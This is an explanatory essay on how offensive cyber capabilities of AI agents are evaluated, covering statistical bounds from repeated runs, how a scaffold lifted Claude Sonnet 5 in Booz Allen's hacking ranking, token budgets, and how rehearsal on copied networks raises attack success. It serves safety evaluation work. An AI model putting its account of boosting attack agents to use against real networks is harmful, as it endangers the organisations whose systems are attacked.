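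### Runs and networks

A test on one new network can show how reliably an agent attacks that network, but it gives very little evidence about other networks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, but even that record leaves some doubt about its reliability there, which evaluators usually express as a 95% confidence interval.

The lower bound of the interval is the success rate at which an unbroken run of successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. For n successes in n independent tries,

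lower bound = 0.025^(1/n)

With n = 12 this gives about 73.5%. The data therefore fit any success rate on Zero Energy from about 73.5% to 100%.

Judging the danger to a hospital requires a different measure, the share of similar networks the agent could solve. On that measure, Zero Energy is one network solved out of one. The lower bound is therefore 2.5%, so the result is compatible with an agent that fails on almost every similar network. Even this weak bound would apply only if AISI had drawn the network at random from a larger group, but AISI designed the network itself.

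| Number tried, all solved | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 47.8% |
| 12 | 73.5% |
| 35 | 90.0% |
| 72 | 95.0% |

The bound applies to a single network if the first column counts runs on that network, and to a whole group of networks if the column counts networks drawn at random from that group. A thousand successful runs on Zero Energy would raise the bound for Zero Energy to 99.6% but leave the bound for similar networks at 2.5%.

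The same is true when an agent succeeds only some of the time. If evaluators test an agent on *m* randomly chosen networks, with *k* runs on each, the standard error of its average success rate (the typical size of the sampling error) is

standard error = √[B/m + W/(m × k)]

where B is how much the true success rate varies between networks and W is how much results vary between runs on the same network, both measured as variances. More runs shrink only the part with W.

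If an agent succeeds 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between networks, then the between-network variance B is 0.09 and the within-network variance W is 0.15. Twelve runs on one network give a standard error of 32 points, and unlimited runs on that network would only reduce it to 30. One run on each of 12 networks gives a standard error of 14 points.

Unfortunately, it is easier to add runs than to build more good networks like Zero Energy. A generator can produce many networks easily, but they all share its assumptions, so 50 of them may provide far less evidence than 50 independent designs. SRE-Bench has a similar limit because its 262 compiled programs come from only 19 originals, and a model that understands one version of a program may find the others easier.

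Training specialised RL agents adds another source of chance, because two runs with the same settings can produce agents of very different skill. Hicks and colleagues say that a result is statistically valid only if it comes from several independent training runs, each with its own random seed, and that security research often lacks this check. An evaluator can test a single finished agent to learn how dangerous it is, but needs to test several separately trained agents to support a claim about the training method.

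### How a scaffold changed Booz Allen's ranking

Even when evaluators use the same model and the same network, the scaffold can change the result. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 language models on an index of attacking skill. The US consulting firm gave each model control of an attacking machine, where it typed one command at a time with no scaffold to help it. The index is a simple average:

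index = (vulnerability research score + intrusion score) / 2

The vulnerability research score measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs. The intrusion score measures how far it gets through a test network, with and without a stolen login. Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with scores of 74 and 86, for an index of 80. Claude Sonnet 5, which got into the network but no further, came 15th with 0 and 27, for an index of 13.

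Booz Allen then reports that Claude Sonnet "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance" when the firm added an attack harness, its name for a scaffold. A reader who saw only the ranking would have thought Sonnet 5 was a minor threat.

Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, covers the result under a headline saying that cheap software "erased" the ranking. The headline overstates the result. Booz Allen names only one model that drew level, and publishes neither its score with the scaffold nor a new ranking. It doesn't say whether Mythos had the same help, so Mythos might have pulled ahead again with a scaffold of its own. The comparison probably covers only the intrusion half of the index. The account gives no evidence that the scaffold raised Sonnet's vulnerability research score from 0 to near 74.

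Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that a good match between model and scaffold changed results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time. GPT-5's score on Lin and colleagues' university network also depended heavily on the scaffold.

Testing every model without a scaffold is a reasonable way to compare them under the same conditions, but it estimates danger poorly because an attacker will use whatever scaffold works best. Evaluators can do both by giving every model the same simple scaffold, then retesting the most capable ones with the best scaffold available for each. Booz Allen acknowledges that it doesn't yet know what Chinese and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) could do with scaffolds designed for them.

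An October update by Booz Allen (2026) extends the ranking to 30 models, still without scaffolds, and puts Claude Opus 5 first. It also marks models that refused to attack unless their provider had given special authorisation, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8. A low intrusion score for one of those models measures its willingness to attack under those conditions, and its ability might be much higher.

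### What to report with a score

Evaluators should publish the test conditions that can affect a score along with the score itself. At minimum, they should report the agent's success rate on both seen and unseen networks, scored in the same way. If they report only the unseen score, readers can't tell whether a low-scoring agent failed to transfer its skill or never had much. If evaluators don't know which networks the agent has seen, as is usual for language models, they should say so instead of calling the test network "unseen".

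Evaluators should also state what they know about training exposure. For a specialised RL agent, they can list every training network. A language model's developer could instead give the date each stage of training ended, say whether the model practised on cyber tasks, and describe how similar those tasks were to the test. OpenAI already provides something like this for other tests. In its jailbreak evaluations, half the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had kept out of training. It also revised the system card a few days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training.

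Evaluations should also describe any learning during the test, including practice runs, resets and feedback. Ondřej and colleagues' table of each agent's privileges is a useful example. Feedback is easy to overlook. In AISI's tests of cyber skills, models were told whether they had completed a task and could keep trying if they hadn't. Such feedback is realistic when an attacker can see that a break-in has worked, but less so when success is hard to recognise.

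The amount of computation can matter as much as the scaffold. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. In the main experiments, they allowed 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as evaluators usually do. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, including the cybersecurity ones, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A test with a small token budget may therefore miss much of the progress from one model to the next.

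McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of performance against computation instead of a single score, and comparing models at equal budgets. The low end of the curve shows what someone with little money could do with a model, and the high end shows what a well-funded attacker could do.

Evaluations should also report limits on time or the number of steps, because a low score caused by these limits can be mistaken for a lack of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the new ExploitBench partly because of a 300-turn limit. OpenAI says the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. With that score, Astra's result is just over three times Sol's, rather than about seven times.

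Evaluators should say what a network's defences could do. "Defended" can mean that software blocks some attacks, that sensors record them, or that someone responds. Booz Allen calls its network "defended", but its description of the method mentions only logs and sensors, so a reader can't tell whether anything tried to stop the models. AISI is clearer about which defences its older ranges lacked.

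### Rehearsal before an attack

Even with all of this information, a low score on a held-out network doesn't establish that an agent is safe, because an attacker might give the agent the practice that the evaluators withheld. Many organisations use the same widely available software, so an attacker could build a network resembling the target for the agent to practise on.

MAML may have beaten the DQN agents in NetSecGame partly because it had practice on the held-out network. More broadly, OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" because fine-tuning (further training) or a different scaffold could bring out more capability.

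An evaluator who assumes unlimited rehearsal can learn nothing from any test, because even a very crude agent with an exact copy of the network and endless attempts would get in if a way in existed. Nguyen's program that tried every possible action got into PenGym's emulated network. Under that assumption, the program would count as just as dangerous there as a skilled agent that got in on its first attempt.

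Real attackers can't rehearse without limit. They usually don't know enough about the target network to copy it accurately, building the copy costs money, and the target may change before they finish. They also have to carry out the final attack on a network they can't reset. How much these limits matter depends on the attacker. For example, a former employee could build a much better copy than a stranger.

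The rehearsal argument is therefore a good reason to measure the effect of practice, and a bad reason to dismiss low scores. Evaluators could report two numbers, a frozen score from an agent that has had no practice for the test, and a score after a stated amount of adaptation:

gain from adaptation = score after adaptation − frozen score

The figures below are invented. Each agent practises on one network and takes the test on another.

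| Agent | Frozen score | After 10 practice runs | After 100 practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 45% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 52% | 55% |

On frozen scores alone, C looks the most dangerous, and A and B look equally dangerous. But B overtakes C somewhere between 10 and 100 practice runs, so an attacker who can do 100 would choose B. A's scores are more reassuring than its frozen score alone, because substantial practice barely helped it.

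Publishing only the scores after practice would also hide that an attacker can use C immediately against many organisations, while B needs preparation. A frozen score is also easier to measure and easier for another team to reproduce. A score after adaptation depends on many more choices, including which network the agent practises on, how often that network resets and what feedback the agent gets, and evaluators could use each choice to make an agent look better or worse.

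The practice network has to be separate from the test network. Otherwise the score measures how well the agent attacks a network it has already practiced on, as MAML's score did, and shouldn't be reported as a result on unseen networks.

How much adaptation an evaluation allows should depend on who could use the agent. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an outside attacker can usually change its instructions, memory and scaffold, but can't retrain it without the developer's cooperation. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain a model with downloadable weights. Booz Allen notes that GLM-5.3-Flash, the highest-placed Chinese model in its October ranking, can run on a user's own computer and carry out attacks without screening by its provider. For a model like that, a frozen agent's score is a weaker guide to the danger, so evaluators have more reason to measure the effect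 of further training.

Any fixed amount of practice is somewhat arbitrary, so it is better to test several amounts than one, as with computation. A low score after 100 practice runs shows that this much practice, done in this way, wasn't enough. It doesn't show what 10,000 runs would do, or what a more skilful attacker would achieve with the same 100. The amount of practice hardly matters when the frozen score is high, because an agent that beats Zero Energy every time without practice doesn't need to rehearse for that network.

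Evaluators can restore a saved copy of the agent before each test so that practice in one trial doesn't affect the next. But if they adjust the amount or kind of practice after seeing results on the test network, they begin fitting their method to that network, and it is no longer a fair test. Becker and colleagues did something similar when they kept moving failed test arrangements into training. Evaluators who make such adjustments need a new network for the final score.
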